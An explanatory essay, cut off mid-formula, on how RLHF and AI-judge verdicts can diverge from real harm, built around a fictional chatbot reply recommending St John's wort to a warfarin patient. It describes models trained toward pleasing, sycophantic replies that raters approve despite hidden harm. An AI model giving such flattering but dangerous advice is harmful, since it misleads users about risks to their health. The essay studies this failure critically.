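# Harmful and judged harmful: where human verdicts fail as a stand-in for harm

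## How human verdicts come to stand for harm in AI training

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want their models to avoid harmful outputs. Nobody has a formula that a computer could use to detect harm, so developers have relied heavily on people. They show people samples of a model's writing, collect their verdicts, and adjust the model to produce more of what they approved and less of what they rejected. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

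Being harmful is easy to confuse with being judged harmful. An output is *harmful* if it leaves someone worse off, whether or not anyone notices, though philosophers disagree about what counts as "worse off". An output is *judged harmful* if a given rater calls it harmful, on given evidence, at a given time. A rater is anyone whose verdict the developers collect, whether a paid annotator, an expert, or a user who presses a thumbs-up button. Training uses only the verdict, so when the verdict is wrong about the harm, the model learns from a mistake that isn't marked in the data.

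### A reply about St John's wort

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks for a herbal remedy for low mood. In a warm, fluent reply, the chatbot sympathizes and recommends St John's wort, which weakens warfarin. It then explains how people usually take the herb and suggests giving it a few weeks.

The interaction in this fictional exchange is real. *Clinical relevance of St. John's wort drug interactions revisited* (Nicolussi, Drewe and colleagues, 2020) reports that preparations of the herb strongly activate the pregnane X receptor, a protein that raises the body's output of drug-processing enzymes, and that the herb changes how the body handles drugs including warfarin. The review *Updates on the Clinical Evidenced Herb-Warfarin Interactions* describes a randomised crossover trial in which 12 healthy people took the herb three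 times a day for two weeks. Their total exposure to a single 25 mg dose of warfarin fell by about a quarter. The review also mentions seven reports of weakened warfarin that reached the Swedish medicines regulator in 1998 and 1999. Another case it mentions suggests the opposite effect, as an 85-year-old on warfarin developed bleeding in the gut a month after starting the herb.

The evidence comes from one small trial and a handful of case reports, so the size of the effect in any particular patient is uncertain. Medsafe (2022), New Zealand's medicines regulator, still states that patients on warfarin must not use St John's wort, and Britain's NHS also warns against the combination. The British Heart Foundation says that taking the herb with blood-thinning medicines raises the risk of clots.

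Suppose a person follows a model's advice and, some weeks later, develops a clot that warfarin at full strength would have prevented. The reply was harmful. But general raters with no medical training, reading it on the day the model produces it, find it kind, clear and useful, and approve it.

### From a verdict to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect raters' preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what raters will prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

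A rater typically sees a conversation and two candidate replies, and follows written instructions, often long and full of corner cases, that the developer has agreed with a data company. The rater marks a preference on a scale, for instance five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a record of which reply the rater preferred, which discards much of this detail. Ordinary users also supply verdicts when an application asks them to choose between two replies or puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under one.

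Raters' verdicts depend heavily on their instructions. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 3 and were explicitly told to leave safety out of that score. A bare refusal earned 0, a refusal with a useful next step earned 1, and a reasonably complete answer earned 2. On this scale, a reply that only sends the warfarin patient to a pharmacist would get about 1, and the St John's wort reply would get 2 or 3. Raters could object to the herb only in a separate verdict on safety.

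*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints instructions for an AI judge that a human rater could use unchanged. The judge must consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care". The judge then answers YES or NO to whether the response is harmful. The St John's wort reply is polite and breaks no law. The criterion about modesty and care is the most relevant to it, but a friendly line about starting with a low dose would satisfy many readers. They would be judging the manner of the advice, when the danger is the herb's effect on the drug.

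A preference is also weaker than an endorsement. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any absolute sense. If both replies recommend St John's wort, the rater still picks one, and it goes into the data as the better reply.

Training may require scores for far more outputs than people could read, which is where the reward model comes in. The usual design rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each reply a hidden score *r*, and it gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

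$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that A wins depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The function σ turns that gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance. If 80 raters in 100 prefer the St John's wort reply to a cautious one, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

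Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair they compute a penalty,

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

and bring its average down. The penalty is small when the winner already has the higher score and grows when the order is wrong. With a gap of 1.39 it comes to about 0.22 for a rater who agrees with the ordering and 1.61 for one who disagrees.

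Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero and no point on it marks where harm begins. The inputs are texts and choices between texts. They don't include whether the patient later had a clot, so that fact can influence the scores only if a rater foresaw it.

For the final step, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard objective. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the distribution of replies π that maximises

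$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another. The larger the number β, the harder training pushes towards high reward relative to this penalty. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e* raised to β times its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two warfarin replies, whose rewards differ by 1.39, this multiplies the odds of the St John's wort reply against the cautious one by four when β is 1 and by sixteen when β is 2. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but they shift the probabilities in the same direction.

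Shapira and colleagues contrast this arrangement with tasks where a program can check the answer, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Medical advice to a stranger has no equivalent set of tests. If the reward for a checkable task favours bad answers, someone specified the checker wrongly. A reward learned from preferences can favour bad answers even when it matches the raters' preferences faithfully, because the raters favoured those answers too.

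### When an AI model gives the verdict

Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers now get a large share of their feedback from models, usually by having a model apply written principles.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced the best-known method of this kind under the name Constitutional AI. The developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to those principles, and the developers train it on the revised versions. Then a model reads pairs of answers, together with principles from the list, and picks the better answer in each pair. RLHF then proceeds as before, with the model's picks replacing human ones. Anthropic reported in an early account that the resulting model had received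 no human data on harmlessness. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 replaces the list of standalone principles with longer explanations of the values behind them. Claude uses this constitution to construct training data that include "rankings of possible responses".

OpenAI's approach for GPT-5 scores single replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1. The safety score is 0 for a severe or definite violation of the written policy on the topic and 1 for full compliance, so a reply that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is.

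Both scores are based only on the prompt and the final response. Suppose the St John's wort reply gets 0.9 for helpfulness and a referral to a pharmacist gets 0.6. If both get a safety score of 1, the St John's wort reply ranks higher, at 0.9 to 0.6. The order reverses only if one of the scores reflects the drug interaction. The safety categories that Yuan and colleagues discuss, which include wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, don't fit a question about low mood well. But the helpfulness score covers the user's underlying well-being, so a knowledgeable grader could give the St John's wort reply a lower score there.

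People still make some of the judgments used in AI training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks of its crowd workers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback remains central, even though training now often includes data that models generate from written specifications. They add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Such datasets can miss a harm that takes weeks to appear.

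In the warfarin case, an AI judge is probably closer to the harm than a human one. The interaction appears in standard patient leaflets, and a current frontier model would very likely recognise it and reject the reply that general raters let through. But the model would still be applying a standard that people wrote to a text it was given, without access to what the patient did next or what happened to her. Like a person, it would miss a harm that neither the principles nor the text brought to its attention. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy with little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. Scattered mistakes by many raters partly cancel out when a reward model averages over them. Averaging does not help when a single judge model has a blind spot, because it repeats the same mistake on every pair where the blind spot matters.

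### Two concepts and two kinds of error

Two terms from philosophy help describe how "harmful" relates to "judged harmful". The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its *intension* is the condition that determines what it applies to in any possible case. W. V. Quine's well-known example, from his 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, is that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps have the same extension but differ in meaning. Someone who identified animals with hearts by looking for kidneys might never make a mistake, but she would still be checking for something else, and she would misclassify any animal that had a heart but no kidneys.

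"Harmful" and "judged harmful" differ in intension in the same way, since the first depends on what happens to people and the second on what a rater says. Whether they have the same extension over a given set of outputs is a factual question to settle case by case. The answer can change with the rater, the evidence and the date, because a judgment depends on all three. The extensions may coincide almost perfectly for easy cases, such as a reply that urges a distressed user to hurt himself, but they differ in the warfarin case.

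People can fail to judge a harmful output harmful (a *missed harm*) or judge a harmless output harmful (a *false alarm*).

| | Judged harmful | Not judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A pharmacist rejects the St John's wort reply | **Missed harm:** general raters approve the St John's wort reply |
| **Not harmful** | **False alarm:** a rater rejects a reply that suggests a low dose of paracetamol to a warfarin patient with a headache | General raters approve a reply that sends the patient to a pharmacist |

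The false alarm in the table is an easy mistake to make. The NHS considers paracetamol safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain, though it cautions about taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days. It tells warfarin patients not to take aspirin or ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, and a rater who half remembers this advice may suppose that all painkillers are dangerous with warfarin.

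In training, a missed harm rewards the model for a reply that hurts someone, and a false alarm penalises it for a reply that would have done no damage and might have helped. The table's columns record what raters said, so developers can fill them in from their data. To choose the right row, they need other evidence, such as a blood test, a specialist's opinion, or a look at the patient a month later. Agreement among raters can't replace this evidence. If a hundred general raters all approve the St John's wort reply, it is still a missed harm. Asking a pharmacist would move the reply to the other column, but by then the reward model may already have learned from the hundred approvals.

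## What it is for something to be harmful

Most philosophers who write about harm start from a comparison. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if, all things considered, she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this as a comparison between how the person fares as a result of the event and how she fares in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur, which is roughly the world that otherwise differs least from ours. Carlson, a critic, calls this probably the most widely held account. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper in which the philosopher Adam Wingårdh attacks accounts of this kind, also calls them dominant.

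Suppose we could measure the warfarin patient's welfare, or how well her life goes for her, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented. If the chatbot had never replied, she would have stayed at 60, in low mood but protected by her warfarin. The St John's wort reply improves her mood, which raises her welfare by 5 points, but it also leads to a clot, which lowers it by 35. She ends at 30, so the reply has harmed her by 30 points overall, although it also did her some good.

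A second patient reads the same words, takes the herb, never has a clot and ends at 65. On this account the reply benefited her. Harm in this sense is a property of a reply given to a particular person with particular consequences, and "risky" is a better word for the text itself.

The size of the harm also depends on what would have replaced the reply. If the chatbot would otherwise have sent the first patient to a pharmacist who found her a safe treatment, and she would have reached 70, the harm is 40. A rater who compares two replies sees one alternative, which may not be the one the patient would otherwise have received.

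### Preemption and failing to benefit

Now suppose a magazine on the patient's kitchen table contains the same tip. If the chatbot hadn't recommended the herb, she would have read the tip in the magazine that evening, taken the herb and had the same clot. She ends at 30 either way, so the counterfactual account implies that the reply didn't harm her. That is hard to accept, because she acted on the reply. A developer who excuses a bad answer by saying the user could have found it elsewhere relies on the same inference.

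Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

Neil Feit, who defends the account, replies that the two events together harm Batman, since he would have been better off if neither had happened. This reply is harder to apply to a case in Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed both. The double spraying never happened, so a defender has to find another event that harmed Batman together with the single spraying, perhaps something in the Joker's state of mind. The Joker could also have left Batman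 alone, which makes it odd to call what he did harmless.

The account also seems to imply harm where there is none. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account the decision harms him, but intuitively Batman has only failed to benefit him. Likewise, a chatbot might send the warfarin patient to a pharmacist without mentioning a free course of therapy that would have helped her more. If that counts as harm, nearly every reply is harmful, because a better one nearly always exists. Defenders answer that not doing something isn't an event. Johansson and Risberg think the golf clubs case is unclear and that it may be reasonable to suspend judgment.

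Carlson objects that the account conflicts with the reasons people have to care about harm. Johansson and Risberg borrow a case from him in which Batman faces four buttons. Suppose they would leave him with well-being levels of 90, 85, 20 and 10. If he pressed the second, he would otherwise have pressed the first, so pressing the second would harm him. If he pressed the third, he would otherwise have pressed the fourth, so pressing the third would not harm him. Someone who chose by avoiding harm would therefore take 20 over 85. A training signal that rewarded replies just for being harmless in this sense would have the same defect.

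### Getting worse, and being in a bad state

On a rival view, the *temporal account*, an event harms someone if it makes her worse off than she was before. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, calls this the historical view. It easily handles the magazine case, since the patient falls from 60 to 30 whatever else might have happened. It fails when someone was about to improve. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. His welfare is the same afterwards as before, yet she has plainly harmed him.

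*Non-comparative* accounts explain harm in terms of bad states, without any comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, which holds that causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm her. Seana Shiffrin instead understands a harm as a condition that clashes severely with the person's will. Rabenberg objects to Shiffrin's version that breaking an unconscious person's arm harms him even if it heals before he wakes. Against bad-state accounts generally, Rabenberg thinks that losing a thousand dollars harms a billionaire, although she remains extremely well off. He also imagines a magician who replaces someone's torn-off arm with a new one that hurts when raised, which is a bad state of a kind even though the magician has done the person a favour.

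| Case | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative (bad state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The herb causes a clot | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| The magazine would have led to the same clot | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| The chatbot doesn't mention the therapy | Harm, if the silence counts as an event | No harm | No harm |
| The drug halts a recovery | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| The billionaire loses a thousand dollars | Harm | Harm | No harm |
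| The magician supplies an imperfect arm | No harm | No harm | Harm |

No account matches intuition in every case. De Villiers-Botha reports in *Harm* that Bradley regards the counterfactual account as the most plausible one available but fatally flawed. Bradley concludes that the concept of harm is itself at fault, a "Frankensteinian jumble" that moral theory should replace with more coherent notions. Johansson and Risberg reply that there is a good and obvious analysis, on which to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. This analysis fits the cases well, partly because it leaves "adversely affect" unanalysed, so anyone unsure whether Batman harmed Robin will be equally unsure whether he adversely affected him.

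Bradley may be right that the word "harm" covers several relations, in which case instructions that ask raters whether a reply is "harmful" are vaguer than they look. But the obvious replacements, such as being worse off than under a stated alternative or losing one's health, would still be facts about the patient, so a developer who dropped the word would still have to find out whether she had a clot.

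### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the context and *y* the outcome. Let *ā* be a default action chosen for comparison, and let *U* measure how good things are for the user. With a finite number of outcomes, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

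The sum runs over each outcome *y\** that the default action might have produced, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the outcomes in which the user would have done better. If the default for the patient who ended at 30 is "no reply", and she would certainly have stayed at 60 under it, the harm is 30. If there was a one-in-ten chance that she would have had the clot anyway, without the lift in mood, she would have ended at 25 in that case, which adds nothing because 25 is below 30. The harm is then 0.9 × 30, or 27.

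Averaging the harm over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm before anyone acts. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so survival figures alone can't distinguish them. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients, half of whom would have survived the disease, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

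They then prove a theorem that bears on learning from feedback. An action is strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem covers any objective that scores only the action, the context and the actual outcome, and so ignores what would have happened otherwise. The usual kind of reward learned from users is such an objective. Under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a strictly harmful policy maximise the objective, even if developers retrained the system after the change.

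Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, *d*, in place of a default action. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse for her than *d*;
- the event, rather than some alternative event, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets the analyst hold other facts at their actual values while imagining the alternative. *Strict* harm also requires that the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

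The magazine case shows how the two definitions differ. If the default *d* is 60, the patient, who ended at 30, finished below it. If the chatbot hadn't recommended the herb, and we hold fixed the fact that she never acted on the magazine, she would have stayed at 60. So the reply harmed her by the definition of Beckers and colleagues. It also strictly harmed her, because the real alternative would have been no worse than what happened. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives 0, because without the recommendation she would have turned to the magazine. They also offer a *path-specific* version, in which the analyst excludes the reply's effect on whether she acts on the magazine, and that gives 30. They regard 0 and 30 as answers to different questions. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths freely makes it too easy for the analyst to tailor the result.

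Holding facts fixed has its own problems, as Richens and colleagues show with the case of a drowning soldier. His officer decides not to swim out to him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter never fired and imagine the rescue, the soldier lives. The definition of Beckers and colleagues then implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. Holding facts fixed gave a sensible answer about the magazine, but it gives a strange one here. Neither definition seems to fit every case without some judgment from the person applying it.

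### Where a rater could enter

Together, these accounts refer to how well a person fares, what caused it, and how she was faring before or would have fared otherwise. None of them mentions anyone's verdict on the event. If the hundred approvals of the reply had been rejections, but the patient's clot and everything that led to it were unchanged, every figure above would be the same. A verdict can change what happens, for example when a rejection keeps the reply from reaching the patient, but then it matters as a cause, just as a pharmacist's phone call would.

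Even an infallible verdict would be separate from the harm. Johansson and Risberg imagine a nearly omniscient being who believes that Robin is in intense pain whenever he is. If the being hadn't formed the belief, that would have been because Robin wasn't in pain. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the belief harms Robin. Johansson and Risberg count this against the account. The pain, and whatever led to it, is what makes his life worse.

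Someone has to choose the defaults, so opinion can affect which comparison we make, but it doesn't determine the result of that comparison. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about *d*. They suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Custom is a fact about people's attitudes, and it sets the level against which we measure the waiter's income, but a diner who wrongly believes that she left a tip doesn't raise that income. Similarly, two analysts who disagree about whether to compare the herb reply with silence or with a referral are asking different questions. Once they agree on one, the answer depends on what happened to the patient, or would have happened.

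### When welfare depends on what people want

Theories of welfare disagree about what the numbers measure. Hedonists count pleasure and pain, while objective-list theorists count goods such as health and friendship whether or not the person wants them. On a desire-based theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Bradley and Rabenberg hold that an account of harm should be neutral between such theories. One could therefore object that if desires help to make events good or bad for people, attitudes are part of what harm is, and a thumbs-down may be closer to the harm than argued so far.

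Johansson and Risberg describe a case in which Robin strongly desires not to wear synthetic fibres, but wears them. This has no further effects. On a simple desire-based view, wearing them still harms him because he wants not to, so his attitude is part of the harm.

But suppose Robin thinks his shirt is cotton because it is mislabelled. He approves of the shirt when asked, but his desire is still frustrated, so on the same view the shirt still harms him. On that view, harm depends on his desire about what he wears. His verdict on the shirt is a different attitude, which depends on what he believes about it.

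The desires must also belong to the person whose welfare is in question. The desires of the hundred raters who approve the herb reply bear on how the raters' own lives go. A rater who badly wants strangers to avoid clots might count as slightly worse off when the patient has one, but that would be a harm to the rater. Richens and colleagues likewise use *U* in their formula to represent the user's preferences, and they note that the system acting on her behalf may know nothing about those preferences.

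Beckers and colleagues allow an exception. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, they say, we may use the parent's utility function to decide whether the refusal harms the child. A desire theorist might well resist this, because the standard is no longer the child's own. Even then, a utility function only ranks outcomes, while approving a snack also involves a guess about which outcome will follow. A parent who ranks health above pleasure can therefore still approve a snack that makes the child ill.

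The rater is often also the person affected, as when a user presses a button under a reply. The warfarin patient might press thumbs-up on the first day because the reply pleases her. She wants to feel better, but she wants much more strongly not to have a clot. On a desire-based theory, the reply harms her because it leads to a clot, which frustrates the stronger desire, and her own rating misses this harm. Some desire theorists count only what she would want if she were fully informed. This moves them towards the idea that an ideal judge settles what is harmful, and it makes her actual thumbs-up an even worse guide to harm.

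Her verdict is much better evidence when her desire is about the reply itself. If she has asked the chatbot not to joke about her illness and it does, she can see at once that the reply goes against her wish, so her thumbs-down is unlikely to be mistaken. The joke would be just as unwelcome if she had no way to rate it.

A user could also want, for its own sake, never to read a reply that she disapproves of. Her disapproval would then be part of what makes a reply bad for her, so verdict and harm would partly coincide. But this desire is unusual, and only her own disapproval can frustrate it. A stranger's rating of the same reply would be, at best, a guess about whether she would disapprove.

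## What it is for something to be judged harmful

A pharmacist judges the St John's wort reply harmful, and a hundred general raters don't. It makes no sense to ask which side is right about whether the reply is *judged* harmful, because the phrase has gaps in it, much as "to the left" does until someone names a viewpoint. It is true or false of an output only once we know who judges, on what evidence, in answer to what question, and when. Written out in full, a verdict is

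$$J(o;\;r,\,e,\,q,\,t),$$

where *o* is the output, *r* the rater, *e* the evidence, *q* the question and *t* the time. Harm, by contrast, has no place for a rater.

### Filling the gaps

The table fills the gaps in several ways for the warfarin case. The verdicts are guesses at what such people would say.

| Rater | Evidence | Question | Time | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rater | Whole conversation | Is the reply harmful? | Same day | No |
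| Pharmacist | Whole conversation | Is the reply harmful? | Same day | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Last exchange, with no mention of warfarin | Is the reply harmful? | Same day | Perhaps not |
| Pharmacist | Whole conversation | Is the reply offensive, or does it aid a crime? | Same day | No |
| Pharmacist | Whole conversation | Is the reply harmful? | 1990, before the Swedish reports | Probably not |
| The patient | The conversation and how she feels | Is the reply harmful? | First week | No |
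| The patient | The same, plus her doctor's account of the clot | Is the reply harmful? | A month later | Yes |

A rater often has no evidence beyond what the data company shows on the screen. If the patient mentions warfarin early in a long conversation and the pharmacist rating the reply sees only the last exchange, her knowledge of the drug interaction is of little use. A careful pharmacist would still object that the reply never asks about other medicines.

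A verdict can depend on how the question is worded. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. An item broke a rule if it had any of three listed features. One group of participants only said whether each feature was present. Another read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two methods should agree, but with 20 people per item in each group, the share who found a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and forum comments, and by about 20 for school meals and dogs. People were usually less willing to say that an item broke the rule than that it had the forbidden features. Telling the first group what the features were for didn't close the gap. So a developer who asks "Does the reply recommend a remedy without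 checking for interactions?" may get different data from one who asks "Does the reply break our medical policy?", even if the policy forbids exactly that.

The form of the answer can affect the judgment too. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people judging which treatment was more ethical relied more on effectiveness when they had to supply a number that made two treatments equal. They gave more weight to patients' suffering when they rated the treatments or chose between them. Describing the same facts in positive or negative terms also shifts moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments, puts the shift at half a standard deviation, or 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias.

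The timing of a judgment matters mainly because people gain evidence over time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave some novices access to AI models during eight weeks of laboratory work. Those with access thought the models less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while those without access became more confident that the models would have helped them.

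A later verdict isn't always better, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. News of the clot may mislead a rater about whether the St John's wort reply was reckless. It also gives her evidence she lacked about whether the reply was harmful, although she might blame the herb for a clot it didn't cause. Developers have to work with the raters they can find, who may lack some of the evidence an ideal judge would have.

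### What raters respond to besides harm

Schein and Gray (2018) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people compare an act with a rough mental template, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim, and that the act seems more immoral the more closely it matches. They illustrate this with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers assume that the man did something immoral, even though "gish" is not a real verb. Schein and Gray define harm as the intuitive perception of this pattern, so what they call harm can be present when nobody ends up worse off, and absent when somebody does.

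Their theory also holds that the influence runs the other way, so that an act that seems wrong comes to seem harmful. They cite a nineteenth-century health guide in which Dr Kellogg quoted the claim that masturbation had done humanity more damage than plague, war or smallpox. A rater who thinks like this will produce false alarms, judging harmless acts to be harmful. Smoking illustrates the first direction, in which seeing an act as harmful leads people to see it as wrong. According to *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, people long saw smoking as a personal choice, and condemned it morally only once it became clear that secondhand smoke harms children.

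If Schein and Gray are right, raters should object most readily to replies with a visible wrongdoer and a visible victim. A reply that insults the patient fits this pattern better than the St John's wort reply, which is kind and which the patient would probably thank the chatbot for. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the theory concerns moral judgments about acts by intentional agents, and raters may not see a chatbot as one.

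Other psychologists think that people condemn some acts without seeing any harm in them. The best-known evidence comes from Jonathan Haidt, who asked people why it would be wrong for a brother and sister to have consensual, safe sex. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* recounts that the experimenter rejected each reason that appealed to harm, for instance by saying that the couple used contraception, until people had no more reasons. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and concluded that people had not reached their judgment by reasoning about harm. Schein and Gray reply that the researchers assumed the act was harmless, while participants saw plenty of harm in it.

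The dispute continues. *Just wrong?* found dumbfounding in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. It acknowledges that its results could fit an unspoken perception of harm, but cites earlier tests in which a harm principle failed to explain the responses. In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?* (2019), Piazza, Sousa and colleagues reported four studies that separated harm, meaning pain and suffering, from injustice. In a later summary, Piazza writes that injustice mattered most to people's judgments of wrongdoing, though other considerations also contributed.

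Both views give a developer reason to worry about using the word "harmful" on a rating form. Suppose a rater reads a blasphemous joke that upsets nobody. On Schein and Gray's view, the joke may look harmful to him because it seems wrong. On the rival view, he may see no harm in it but tick "harmful" anyway, because the form gives him no other way to disapprove.

Raters may also treat a reply's omissions differently from its advice. Suppose the patient says she already takes St John's wort with her warfarin, and asks only for help with sleep. One reply gives her some sleep tips and doesn't mention the combination. Another encourages her to keep taking the herb. She could have the same clot after either reply, but research on *omission bias* suggests that raters would judge the encouragement more harshly.

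DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, had 151 students rate the wrongness of twelve offences, each in a version where someone acts and a version where he lets it happen. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated causing an injury 20.0 on average and allowing it 11.8. The difference was clear for eleven of the twelve offences, including some without an obvious victim, such as flag-burning, but it disappeared for four offences when students rated the active version first. A later meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, estimates the overall difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.77, and reports some signs of publication bias.

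The bias can affect practical choices as well as blame. In a standard test, a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and the vaccine against it has fatal side effects. Many people refuse the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes this result, but its own experiments didn't find that the bias distorts how people perceive or remember information about vaccines.

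Omission bias need not be a mistake about harm. These students rated wrongness, and someone can consistently think silence is less wrong than encouragement while agreeing that both leave the patient equally badly off. But if raters reject only the encouraging reply, the silent reply enters the training data as acceptable, even though a warning might have led the patient to stop taking the herb.

AI judges may have a stronger version of this bias. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all now old, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and that their answers depended on whether the question was worded so that a given choice meant answering yes or no.

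### Disagreement, and what averaging can fix

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people disagree about harm by asking 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about how to traffic children marked the top. A language model had written the prompts at eleven intended levels of harm, from 0 to 1, and the researchers chose prompts mostly from the middle of that range.

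Raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A nurse or a person in crisis could send that question, and raters can't tell from the prompt which one did.

The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' own traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Direct and imminent dangers, such as harm to children or self-harm, raised ratings. Psychological and social harms went with lower ratings, perhaps because these harms are smaller or harder to picture. We can't tell which from this study, because it has no measure of harm apart from the ratings. It also covers only English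 and American raters, and it tested requests, not a model's replies.

Li and colleagues argue that such disagreement often reflects differences in values, and that safety systems should learn what individual raters think instead of combining their views into one. This seems reasonable for an edgy joke, but it doesn't fit the warfarin case, where the pharmacist and the general rater both want the patient to avoid a clot and differ only about what the herb does. The general raters also agree with one another almost perfectly, so a developer who looked for problems by checking where they disagree would miss the St John's wort reply.

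Developers often combine several *single verdicts* into a *pooled verdict*, such as a majority vote or an average. Suppose they ask *n* raters to estimate the harm to the first warfarin patient, which was 30 points of welfare. Each estimate equals the true harm *h*, plus an error *b* that all the raters share, plus an independent error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average is then

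$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

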